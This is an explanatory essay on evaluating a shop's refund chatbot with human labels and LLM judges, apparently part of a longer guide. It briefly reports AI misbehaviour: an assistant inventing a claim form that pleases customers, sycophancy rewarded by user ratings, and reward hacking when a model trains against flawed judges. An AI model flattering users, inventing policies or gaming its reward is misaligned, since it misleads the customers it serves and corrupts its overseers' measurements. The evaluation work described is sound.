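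*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the model might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic puts the rate of potentially severe cases at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. At a million conversations a day, even the lower rate would mean 100 cases daily. Yet The Decoder reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for this harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Only users who appeared to have acted on what the model wrote tended to rate them poorly.

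The same is probably true of the shop's invented claim form. Promising the form makes a refusal more pleasant, so a customer may well rate that conversation higher than an honest one. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the shop can't tell how much a failure matters from either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

Once a company decides that a failure matters, it can train its model to avoid it. Anthropic found the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic when giving personal guidance, and used them to create training data about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that subject.

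### The case for leaving the decision to people

The argument that people must decide which failures matter has three premises:

1. How much a failure matters depends on the interests of the people it affects.
2. Transcripts don't fully reveal those interests.
3. Someone must answer for the choice.

The first claim is hard to dispute. A wrong deadline costs one customer $30 they soon forget and another the money for a week's food. The shop's only reasons to care about deadlines are their effects on people and on its own obligations.

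*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the second. The researchers collected advice on health and money from three leading models, and asked professionals to invent clients with different levels of vulnerability, for example because of debt, illness or isolation. An LLM judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without the client's profile. For highly vulnerable clients, ratings of the same answers fell from "safe" (5) to "somewhat unsafe" (3) when the judge had the client's profile.

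To test whether users could close the gap by mentioning such circumstances themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question. They chose either the facts that users said they were most likely to disclose or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice closed the gap. The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers didn't validate the judge against human ratings, but the same answer about debt clearly can't be equally safe for everyone.

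Still, a person who reads only the transcript lacks the same facts as a model. In this experiment, a model lowered its ratings when given the profile. Incomplete transcripts are therefore a reason to gather other information, whether a person or a model ranks the failures. The shop could call some of the customers who heard the wrong deadline and ask what they did next.

The main argument for having people decide which failures matter is accountability, since a model can't pay compensation, lose its job or answer to customers. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger, a tribunal held the airline responsible. OpenAI likewise accepted after the GPT-4o episode that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

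But a manager can answer for work that someone else has done, provided the manager understands it well enough to reject it. The argument therefore shows that people must set the standards and approve the ranking, but not that they must rate every failure themselves. To be accountable for a model's ranking, a manager has to read at least some of the transcripts before approving it.

### Could a model rank failures better?

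The most serious objection is that a capable model with written principles would rank failures more consistently than people do. It doesn't get tired, it can apply the same rules to all 10,000 conversations, and the shop can inspect and correct those rules. People's severity ratings are inconsistent enough to make this attractive. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, 25 students rated image captions with one wrong detail and ranked the kinds of error differently from participants in a similar earlier study. Most of the models tested rated wrong colours as less severe than the students did.

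Models can also follow people's values fairly well when someone has written them down. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) crowdsourced explicit criteria for judging answers to contested questions. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that hadn't been used to produce them. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model that scored severity identified between 91.5% and 95.2% of the counselling replies that experts considered harmful. But the experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts on about 90 replies, so this doesn't test whether the model can rank harms by severity.

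Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that uses Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. Claude's severity ratings had looked more accurate in an earlier sample of 198 reports, where experts agreed exactly with about 90% of them, according to Tom's Hardware.

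Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave to the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for prioritising such flaws, and maintainers may have reasons to play down a flaw. But the outside reviewers also found that Claude had overrated many flaws.

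Overrating changes the order of failures when a model raises some ratings more than others, and *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) found that this happens. The study tested eight mostly older models on 240 reports of software flaws, using severity scores agreed between the people who reported the flaws and the companies that owned the software. The best model chose the right severity level for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have scored 39.2%. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models put the rest in higher classes, where they competed for attention with serious flaws.

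Feng and colleagues attribute the errors to models reading possible harm in the reports as demonstrated harm, and missing information as the worst case. In one report, a user could change an email address without entering a password. A newer model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which was not in the report. A model ranking the shop's failures might similarly place an angry customer's "somebody could have died" above a calm description of a scorched kettle.

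People don't always settle how severe a failure is. Two published severity ratings disagreed on three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined closely. Even so, a consistent bias in a model's ratings is a worse problem than scattered disagreement, because running the model again won't reveal it. Someone has to compare the model's ratings with independent ones.

Anthropic's (2026) disclosure ledger allows this comparison because it lists the severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. Anthropic gives priority to those rated high or critical, so a dangerous flaw that Claude underrates could wait a long time for a human reviewer. The shop would have the same problem if its staff read only the conversations a model had ranked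 highest, so they should also rate a few of those it ranked lowest.

### Gaps in the principles

Written principles also often leave open which of two values should take priority. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save 50%. The 12 models they compared gave substantially different answers to over 70,000 of the requests.

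Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. All three judges had the full document, but their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.42). In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, and another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness.

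Even when the judges agreed, the principles didn't always separate better answers from worse ones. In one case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, and all the answers passed, although only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may infer the intended meaning more often. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that greater intelligence won't remove the problem. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. A model that chose consistently between protecting customers and respecting their wishes would still be applying its own preference or someone else's.

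OpenAI has also tried having a model revise the principles. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked answers to value-laden questions, and a model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec agreed with them about 80% of the time. OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements, once with an automated process and once with a researcher who read people's rankings and reasons. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated process missed. A failure of this kind could matter more than hundreds of disagreements about style, though this is a single example and OpenAI notes that the human process won't scale as well.

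Testing a model against every principle doesn't show which failures matter most. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that OpenAI uses to check whether models comply with its Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they don't weight cases by importance. GPT-5 Thinking's failures in the other 11% of cases could be as minor as clumsy formatting or as serious as bad advice in a crisis.

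Because the principles have gaps, they should be improved as cases arise, and models can help find those cases. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution, which needs later rulings because its writers can't foresee everything. The shop could give its refund policy and harm estimates to several models, have each rank the same failures, and send the disagreements to whoever runs customer service. That person can then add a ruling to the policy before the models rank the next month's failures.

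## Building an automated check and testing it against human labels

The refund assistant gives the wrong refund deadline in about 100 of its 10,000 monthly conversations, which costs customers about $3,000. The shop wants to count these errors every month and see whether a fix has worked, without reading every conversation.

The hamel.dev guide advises building automated checks only for failures that remain after easy fixes. If the assistant's instructions never mention the 30 days, for example, somebody can add a line. Suppose instead that the instructions already included that line and the assistant still gets it wrong.

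### Where a fixed rule is enough

A code check needs no human labels if it can test the condition directly. In the guide's example, the test prompts a contact-management assistant to create a contact, then queries the database for exactly one record with the right details. The shop can use a similar query to find refunds paid after day 30. It should try the query on a few cases that ought to pass and a few that ought to fail, including a refund on day 30 itself.

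Checking what the assistant *tells* customers is harder. A program that searches for a number followed by "days" will catch "you have 60 days to return it". It will miss "you've got until the end of June", which may be right or wrong depending on the purchase date, and it will wrongly flag "the money takes five days to arrive". Each new rule fixes one of these errors but probably fails on another phrasing.

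Code is still worth using wherever it can do the job. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a judge's grading rules to bring it closer to expert labels. Agreement levelled off, while fixed constraints in code succeeded. The shop could have its software calculate the deadline and insert it into the reply, so that the model rarely has to write a date. The model would still give some wrong deadlines in free conversation, and catching those requires a judge.

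### A judge with one question

The judge's prompt might instruct it to fail the conversation if the assistant states or clearly implies to the customer a refund deadline other than 30 days after purchase, and to pass it if the deadline is right or the assistant mentions none. The judge also gets the purchase date and the conversation.

According to the guide, the most common mistake is having one judge look for too many kinds of error. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google similarly recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion. When one evaluator scores several criteria, polished writing can raise the score for accuracy, which is known as a halo effect.

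Broad rubrics have another problem, which *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls "silent value completion". If a rubric lists safety and brevity but doesn't say which comes first, it can't decide between a safer answer and a shorter one. A judge that picks one anyway is relying on a priority the rubric doesn't contain, without stating it. If its verdict matches a person's, checking agreement won't reveal the gap. A judge with a single criterion has to make far fewer of these trade-offs.

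However, the judge will miss other kinds of failure, because an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric" (*The Coverage Selection Gap*, 2026). The deadline judge, for example, will pass a conversation in which the assistant calls a scorched kettle safe.

The guide also recommends pass or fail over a score from 1 to 5. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, they choose middle scores to avoid deciding, and detecting a change in an average score takes more examples than detecting a change in a pass rate.

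### Two hundred labels

For each failure mode that needs a judge, the guide recommends 100 to 200 examples labelled by a trusted expert. *Build an expert judge*, in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, says 30 good labels from an expert are far better than 300 from non-experts.

At a failure rate of 1%, though, 200 random conversations would contain about two wrong deadlines. The shop has to go looking for more, perhaps with the crude search for "days" and among complaints about refused refunds. Once it has 100 failures and 100 good conversations, it splits them into three sets:

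| Set | Guide's share | In the shop | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (or training) | 10–20% | 40 | Supplying examples to put in the judge's instructions |
| Development | 40–45% | 80 | Finding disagreements and revising the judge |
| Test | 40–45% | 80 | One final measurement |

The guide recommends 30 to 50 failures and 30 to 50 good examples in each of the development and test sets. Each set therefore needs at least 60 labels, so 100 labels in total are too few, because a set that gets 45% of them would have 45.

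The shop now runs the judge on the development set and reads every case where the judge's verdict differs from the human label. Some differences will occur because the judge wasn't given information it needed, such as a purchase date. Others will occur because the human label is wrong, for example when the person overlooked a date halfway down a long reply.

The most useful disagreements show that the rule is unclear. For example, the assistant correctly refuses a refund on day 41, then invents a form that the customer can send in within 90 days. The judge fails this as a wrong deadline, but the reader had passed it because the shop counts invented claim forms separately. Either answer works, but the shop has to choose one, write it into the rule and relabel similar cases.

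Software can also tune the prompt by trying changes and keeping those that raise agreement. The guide advises reading some disagreements first, because a better prompt can't supply a missing date or correct a bad label.

Every revision fits the judge a little more closely to the development set, so after many rounds it may do well on that set and badly on other data, which is called *overfitting*. The shop therefore uses the test set only once, after it has finished revising the judge. If the test score is much lower than the development score, the shop should investigate why. If it then goes back to revising the judge, it needs a fresh test set.

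In the shop's final test, the judge catches 32 of the 40 failures (80% recall) and passes 38 of the 40 good conversations (a 95% true negative rate). With so few examples, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 65% to 90% for recall and about 83% to 99% for the true negative rate.

### A month of real conversations

Even with these rates, the judge's precision is only 14% on ordinary traffic, because wrong deadlines are rare there. Over a month, it flags 575 conversations, of which 80 contain a wrong deadline and 495 are false alarms.

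The check is still useful for choosing which conversations to read. Someone can read the 575 flagged conversations in about 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole month, and one in seven will contain the failure instead of one in 100. But a manager who sees "575 wrong deadlines" on a chart will think the problem is nearly six times as large as it is.

When a failure is rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from reducing false alarms. If the judge caught all 100 failures, precision would rise only to 17%. A true negative rate of 99% would cut the false alarms to 99 and raise precision to 45%.

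Lagonsin reports that Google recommends chance-corrected measures of agreement such as kappa, but kappa also depends on how common the failure is. The shop's judge has a kappa of 0.75 on the test set, where half the conversations are failures, and 0.22 on the month's traffic, where failures are rare, even though its recall and true negative rate are the same on both. The shop should therefore report recall and true negative rate, and never compare kappas from samples with different shares of failures.

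### Working back to the true rate

If the shop knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the count. Call the true failure rate *p*. Flags come from real failures that the judge catches and from good conversations that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − true negative rate)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with *p* gives

flag rate = (1 − true negative rate) + *p* × (recall + true negative rate − 1)

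and therefore

*p* = (flag rate + true negative rate − 1) / (recall + true negative rate − 1)

The judge flagged 5.75% of conversations, so *p* = (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1%. The formula recovers the number of failures, but the shop can't use it to identify which of the 575 flags are real.

It also breaks down easily. If recall and the true negative rate add up to 1, the judge flags good and bad conversations equally often, and the formula divides by zero. A more common trouble is that the shop doesn't know the true negative rate exactly. With 5.75% flagged and 80% recall, the answer changes like this:

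| True negative rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.3% (impossible) |
| 94.5% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 6.0% |

The results from the shop's 40 good test conversations are consistent with every row of this table. Estimating the true negative rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 good conversations. Labeling that many would be so much work that the shop could reasonably read the whole month's conversations instead.

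For common failures, the correction is much less sensitive to an error in the assumed true negative rate. If the true rate were 14%, assuming a true negative rate of 94% instead of 95% would move the estimate to about 13%. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a related method that models each judge's recall and true negative rate, using five human-labelled datasets for calibration. This cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best group of 14 models. An error of that size is small for a failure that affects a fifth of outputs, but too large for the estimate to be useful when a failure affects 1%.

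For the deadlines, the shop would do better to read 200 of the 575 flagged conversations, chosen at random. It would find about 28 real failures, which suggests about 80 among all the flags. Dividing by the recall of 80% gives an estimate of 100 failures in total. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 70 to 140, and uncertainty about the recall widens it somewhat. False alarms no longer affect the estimate because a person has removed them.

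Both methods assume the judge is as accurate on ordinary traffic as on the test set. If the shop filled the test set with tricky near-misses, the judge will probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations than it did on the test set, and the formula will underestimate the rate.

### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools that millions of teachers use, ran into the same problem with rare failures. Its judges reported 140,000 failures over six months. The company had a second model recheck them, and in 94% of cases that model didn't confirm the problem (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*).

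The company then reworked 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or excessive praise. It made three changes:

- It ran many of the judges several times on each output, up to five, and reported a failure only if every run failed it.
- It chose the model for each judge separately.
- It softened the grading rules. The old rule on praise, for example, could fail a response for three flattering phrases close together. The new one requires at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the teaching.

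On 2,482 invented test cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real failures, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

The improvement is large, but the exact figures slightly overstate how well the new judges perform. MagicSchool tuned them on the same 2,482 cases, so the result is closer to a development score than a test score. People checked all 88 of the new flags by hand, whereas fixed rules helped sort the old ones. Real traffic also contains fewer failures than the invented cases, which the company designed to be difficult.

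Repetition seems to have contributed less than the new rules. Repeated runs of one model mostly make the same mistakes. If three runs made independent mistakes, a judge with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly fail only about 0.01% of good outputs. But when MagicSchool tried three runs with unchanged rules on three of its judges, flags fell by only about 40% on average.

The shop should be careful about copying the more lenient rules. One of MagicSchool's changes counts a failure only if it dominates the response. That makes sense for flattery, but a single wrong date in an otherwise excellent reply still costs a customer $30.

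### What planted failures can show

To check that the new judges, which raised fewer flags, still caught severe failures, MagicSchool planted 570 such failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. In one, a student mentions in the middle of an essay that they want to hurt themselves, and the AI comments only on the essay. The new judges caught all 570. The old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the judge.

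Planted cases are a valuable safeguard. The company discarded one draft of its student safety rules because the judge passed a planted reply that ignored a student's distress. Without the planted cases, that draft might have looked like an improvement because it flagged few replies.

But the perfect score is weak evidence of how many failures the judges miss in practice. Rohlfs and colleagues kept only blatant cases and dropped any on which people and LLM judges disagreed. They also rejected any version of the most critical judges that missed a planted case, so those judges had to score perfectly to be deployed. Even on cases of the same kind, a judge that catches 12 out of 12 could have a true recall as low as 73.5%.

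Planted cases can only test for failures that someone has already thought of. MagicSchool introduced five broad judges to catch new kinds of failure that its specific judges didn't anticipate. These checked whether a response had followed all its instructions. Even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the ordinary test cases, which was too many for its analysts, so the company left them out of the reworked set. It now thinks it is more productive to choose the most important instructions in advance and build a specific judge for each.

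There is some evidence that the broad judges were useful, though. MagicSchool ran them on the 570 planted failures, none of which targeted instruction-following, and they flagged between 75% and 100% of them. The judge that flagged all of them flagged only 2.2% of the ordinary cases. These failures were glaring, and the judges would surely catch fewer subtle ones. Still, a broad judge could be a reasonable way to choose conversations for a person to read, even if it is too noisy for counting failures.

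MagicSchool relies on user feedback to find failures that none of its judges cover. Such feedback would miss the invented claim form, because it pleases customers at first. The shop could test its whole process by having one employee plant an unusual failure without telling whoever writes the checks or reads the transcripts. If nobody notices it within a month, the shop learns that its process can miss failures it didn't anticipate, which a test on known failures couldn't show.

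### Can the judge replace the people who label?

A recall of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do on the same conversations. If two careful employees often disagree about implied deadlines, a judge that disagrees with one of them just as often may be as good as a third employee.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model can replace human labelers. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test sets aside each person in turn and checks whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people. Each comparison uses a statistical test to account for chance, with an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. The model passes if, with that allowance, it does at least as well as the person set aside in at least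 half of the comparisons.

The same comparison gives the probability that the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen person's. This score is easier to act on than a kappa of 0.6, because there is no agreed kappa above which a model can replace human labelers.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten labelled datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. The outcome varied with the model and the prompt, so a pass applies only to the model, prompt and task that were tested. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones would probably pass more often.

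The test takes the other people's labels as the standard, so it can't detect a mistake that they all share. If three of the shop's employees all believe that the 30 days run from delivery, a judge that correctly counts from purchase will look wrong. The paper suggests adjustments for cases where failures are rare, which makes the labels lopsided, and for companies that want to compare the model with a single expert.

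### Length, order and related models

Language models used as judges are known to favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. How much this matters depends on the question the judge is asked.

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared five judge models and found that their preferences for answer length varied, despite the usual warning that judges prefer long answers. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Formatting had a much larger effect than length, and most models favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose.

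The preferred length also changes with the task. In October 2026 data from a commercial benchmark, Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), judges picked longer answers for analysing documents (6,422 tokens, or pieces of words, against 3,405) and shorter ones for identifying a language (58 against 268). These figures can't show whether this is a bias, as Fronset calls it, or whether a good document analysis needs more words. An instruction to "ignore length" might therefore make some judges worse.

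Answer order now seems to have little effect on model judges. In 2023, GPT-4 clearly tended to favour the first answer. Soumik found an order effect of at most 0.04, well below the effect of formatting. Across 54,334 judgments in Fronset's data, the answer shown first scored 0.14 points higher out of 10 than the one shown last. Order can't affect the deadline judge, because it grades one conversation at a time.

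Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models, which Google lists among their known faults. According to the hamel.dev guide, using the same model for the assistant and the judge is still usually fine, as long as the judge does well on the human-labelled test set. That seems right for a narrow question, such as whether a date is correct, because a preference for the model's own style can have little effect on the answer. The risk is greater when the judge rates overall helpfulness.

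Google also suggests comparing at least two different models. When they disagree, someone can read the conversation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have learned the same mistake. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem if a model also wrote the labels used for testing.

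Google also advises running the judge several times on the same output, because large swings in its verdicts suggest that the rule is too vague. But consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since a judge that never receives the purchase date can make the same mistake every time.

### Judges that never see the evidence

A judge can't catch an error that its input doesn't show. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, although one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. The same judge flagged the reply when it also saw the passages.

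In a test by Kumar and colleagues, access to the source text affected judges' accuracy much more than their price did. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, checked whether claims matched a source text. Each judge's score was the average of the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 57% and 59% without the source and between 78% and 80% with it.

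The effect can spread to the product if a model revises its work using a judge's feedback. In one experiment, a model's answers initially met 84% of the constraints in their instructions. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the task, they met only 70%. When the model was told to revise without feedback, they met 87%.

But more material isn't always better. The most relevant 11% of a source gave 98% of the recall of the full source, and placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by two to five points. This fits the hamel.dev guide's advice to give each judge only what its question requires. The deadline judge needs the purchase date, but probably not the full product catalogue.

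Sometimes the evidence a judge needs isn't in the transcript. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that the judge must then be able to look it up, for instance in a database. For the deadline check, a few lines of code can fetch the purchase date and add it to the judge's input, which is cheaper and more predictable than giving the judge a search tool.

Evidence can also be lost by accident before it reaches the judge. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined software that converts recorded agent runs into text for a judge. The software copied the agent's messages but dropped every tool call. Agents often act through a tool call without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to grade were blank.

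All the safeguards reported success. The files matched their digital fingerprints, which proves only that nobody has changed them since they were created. Two checking programs, written separately from the same plan, both reported that the input met all ten requirements.

The judges' answers didn't expose the fault either. They could answer "cannot decide", and Claude Opus 5 did so in both attempts on every blank step that was an error. When the text stopped at the step in question, GPT-5.6 Luna instead flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that were errors and 22 of the 27 that were correct. With the tool calls restored, it flagged 7 of all 30 correct steps, down from 23.

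The missing calls also changed a research result. Xia and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing the rest of a run helps a judge spot an earlier error. For Claude Opus 5, the later context seemed to add 13 more flags on wrong steps than on correct ones, but the difference fell to two when the calls were restored.

Xia and colleagues propose four tests, none of which needs a live judge. In the shop they would look like this:

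1. Create a conversation in which the assistant gives the wrong deadline only through a tool, such as one that sends an email. Check that the email text appears in the judge's input.
2. Break each requirement on purpose and see whether the checking program objects. Both programs in the study noticed a tool call without a result, but neither noticed a result without a call.
3. Make a required check fail, then confirm that nothing from that run reaches the judge.
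4. Change a file after it has passed its checks, and confirm that the software refuses to use it.

The shop should also have someone read 10 of the judge's inputs in full, as the judge receives them. With 53 of 60 steps blank, a few minutes of reading would have revealed the problem. The shop should let the judge answer "cannot decide" and count those answers separately, since a sudden rise may mean that something has gone missing.

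### Keeping the judge in line with people

A judge that passed its test may become inaccurate when the model behind it changes. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind the judge of factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The product hadn't changed, but it took an investigation to establish that. A team should keep its judge on a fixed version of the model where it can, and rerun the labelled examples before moving to a new one.

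The traffic changes too. Netflix describes in unusual detail how it deals with this, in a blog post of 14 October 2026 and a longer paper, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Each week in its experiments, a model wrote hundreds of thousands of short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, for example because it resembled a film they had watched. LLM judges checked each explanation against three essential criteria and sent failures back to be rewritten, with a reason. Netflix dropped any explanation that still failed after three rewrites.

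The writer acts on the judge's reason, so a correct verdict with the wrong reason does harm. Netflix therefore has its human raters give a reason for every failure they mark, and it revises the judge when the judge's reason differs from theirs, even if both agree that the explanation fails.

Each week during the experiments, people regraded a sample of about 300 explanations, weighted toward new titles. Some had passed at once, some had passed after a rewrite, and some had been dropped. At least three raters graded each explanation, and the majority decided the correct label. Netflix then scored the judge and the individual raters against that label. The judge's score could be no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

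For example, if three raters catch 86%, 90% and 94% of the failures, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is four points, so the judge must catch at least 82%. In a week of difficult cases, the raters disagree more and the threshold drops. This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but careless raters also disagree more, which would lower the threshold.

If the judge falls below the bar, software proposes new grading rules, which a person must approve before they take effect. Netflix keeps the old rules in case it needs to restore them. The judge never fell below the bar during the five-week trial, so this repair process remains untested on live traffic.

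Even so, Kong and colleagues report that the weekly reading repeatedly turned up problems that the agreement scores didn't show. Some explanations met every criterion but were still confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that had the same labels but came from very different cultural settings. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, adds that some explanations satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective, such as "exciting". When a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the written guidelines, which changes the instructions for both the raters and the judge.

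The shop can copy the weekly reading, but it can't learn from a small random sample whether the judge's recall has fallen. Only 20 of the 9,425 conversations that the judge passes contain a wrong deadline, so reading 50 of them gives about a 10% chance of seeing one. Netflix had less of a problem because its judge rejected a large share of the explanations. The shop should save every wrong deadline it learns about from complaints, refund disputes and ordinary reading, including those the judge missed, and regularly run the judge on the newest ones.

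## Letting models label training data and carry out the fixes

So far the shop has used its judge only to count wrong refund deadlines. It can also use the judge's verdicts to train the assistant to make fewer of these errors, but the judge's mistakes then do more damage. A missed failure makes the count slightly too low, whereas in training it earns a good score and the assistant becomes more likely to repeat it.

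### From written principles to a reward

Anthropic introduced the best-known early version of this method in 2022 and called it *constitutional AI*. Developers at the time mostly trained models to avoid harm by paying people to compare pairs of answers. Anthropic's researchers instead wrote a short list of principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices and used its scores as the *reward* in a further round of training. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

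*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a newer method back to this work. Instead of one general list of principles, each prompt can have its own rubric. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model in training answers a prompt.
2. An LLM judge decides which of the rubric's criteria the answer meets.
3. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total. The result is the reward.
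4. The training software adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

For example, a customer asks on day 41 whether she can still return a kettle. The shop's rubric might give 5 points for the right deadline, 3 for explaining what she can do with the kettle, and 2 for courtesy. A polite answer that gives the right deadline and nothing else earns 7 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.7.

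Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, while a system called RubricHub generates rubrics automatically from reference answers. If one model writes the rubric, another applies it and a third learns from the result, a failure can pass through the whole process without anyone reading it.

### What speaks for model labels

The main advantage is cost. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three low-priced LLM judges check answers, essays and dialogues against rubrics. Each judge gave about 5,000 verdicts for a total of $2 to $20. A classifier that returns probabilities without written explanations did the same work for six cents. A person taking three minutes per verdict would need 250 hours to give 5,000.

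A model can label all 10,000 of the shop's conversations, including those in languages nobody at the shop speaks, and judge each one by the same written criteria. People's standards shift as they read, which helps them discover failures but makes training labels inconsistent.

Model labels can also be more accurate than those of crowd workers. In a 2023 study by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, ChatGPT's labels for tweets and news articles matched those of trained annotators about 25 percentage points more often, on average, than crowd workers' labels did. Each ChatGPT label cost about a thirtieth as much as a crowd worker's.

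The comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch is less favorable to LLM judges. On the six datasets where they could check how well one human rater agreed with the others, the judges did worse than a typical rater on four, about as well on one, and better on one. That last dataset consisted of answers to everyday questions, and a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68% on it, about as well as the judges. The human labels may also be poor on some of these datasets.

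Human feedback can mislead training too, as OpenAI found when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings. So the shop can reasonably let a model do most of the labelling, if it knows where the model's mistakes are likely to go unnoticed.

### Mistakes that models share

Suppose one model labels the shop's training data and another judges the trained assistant, and each misses 10% of wrong deadlines. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If they tend to miss the same cases, the overlap is larger. For two models that each miss a share *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses,

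share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.6, the overlap is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

| Correlation | Failures that both miss | Share of the labeller's misses that the judge catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 76% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
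| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The three middle correlations come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which compared the errors of nine LLM judges. The correlation between any two judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

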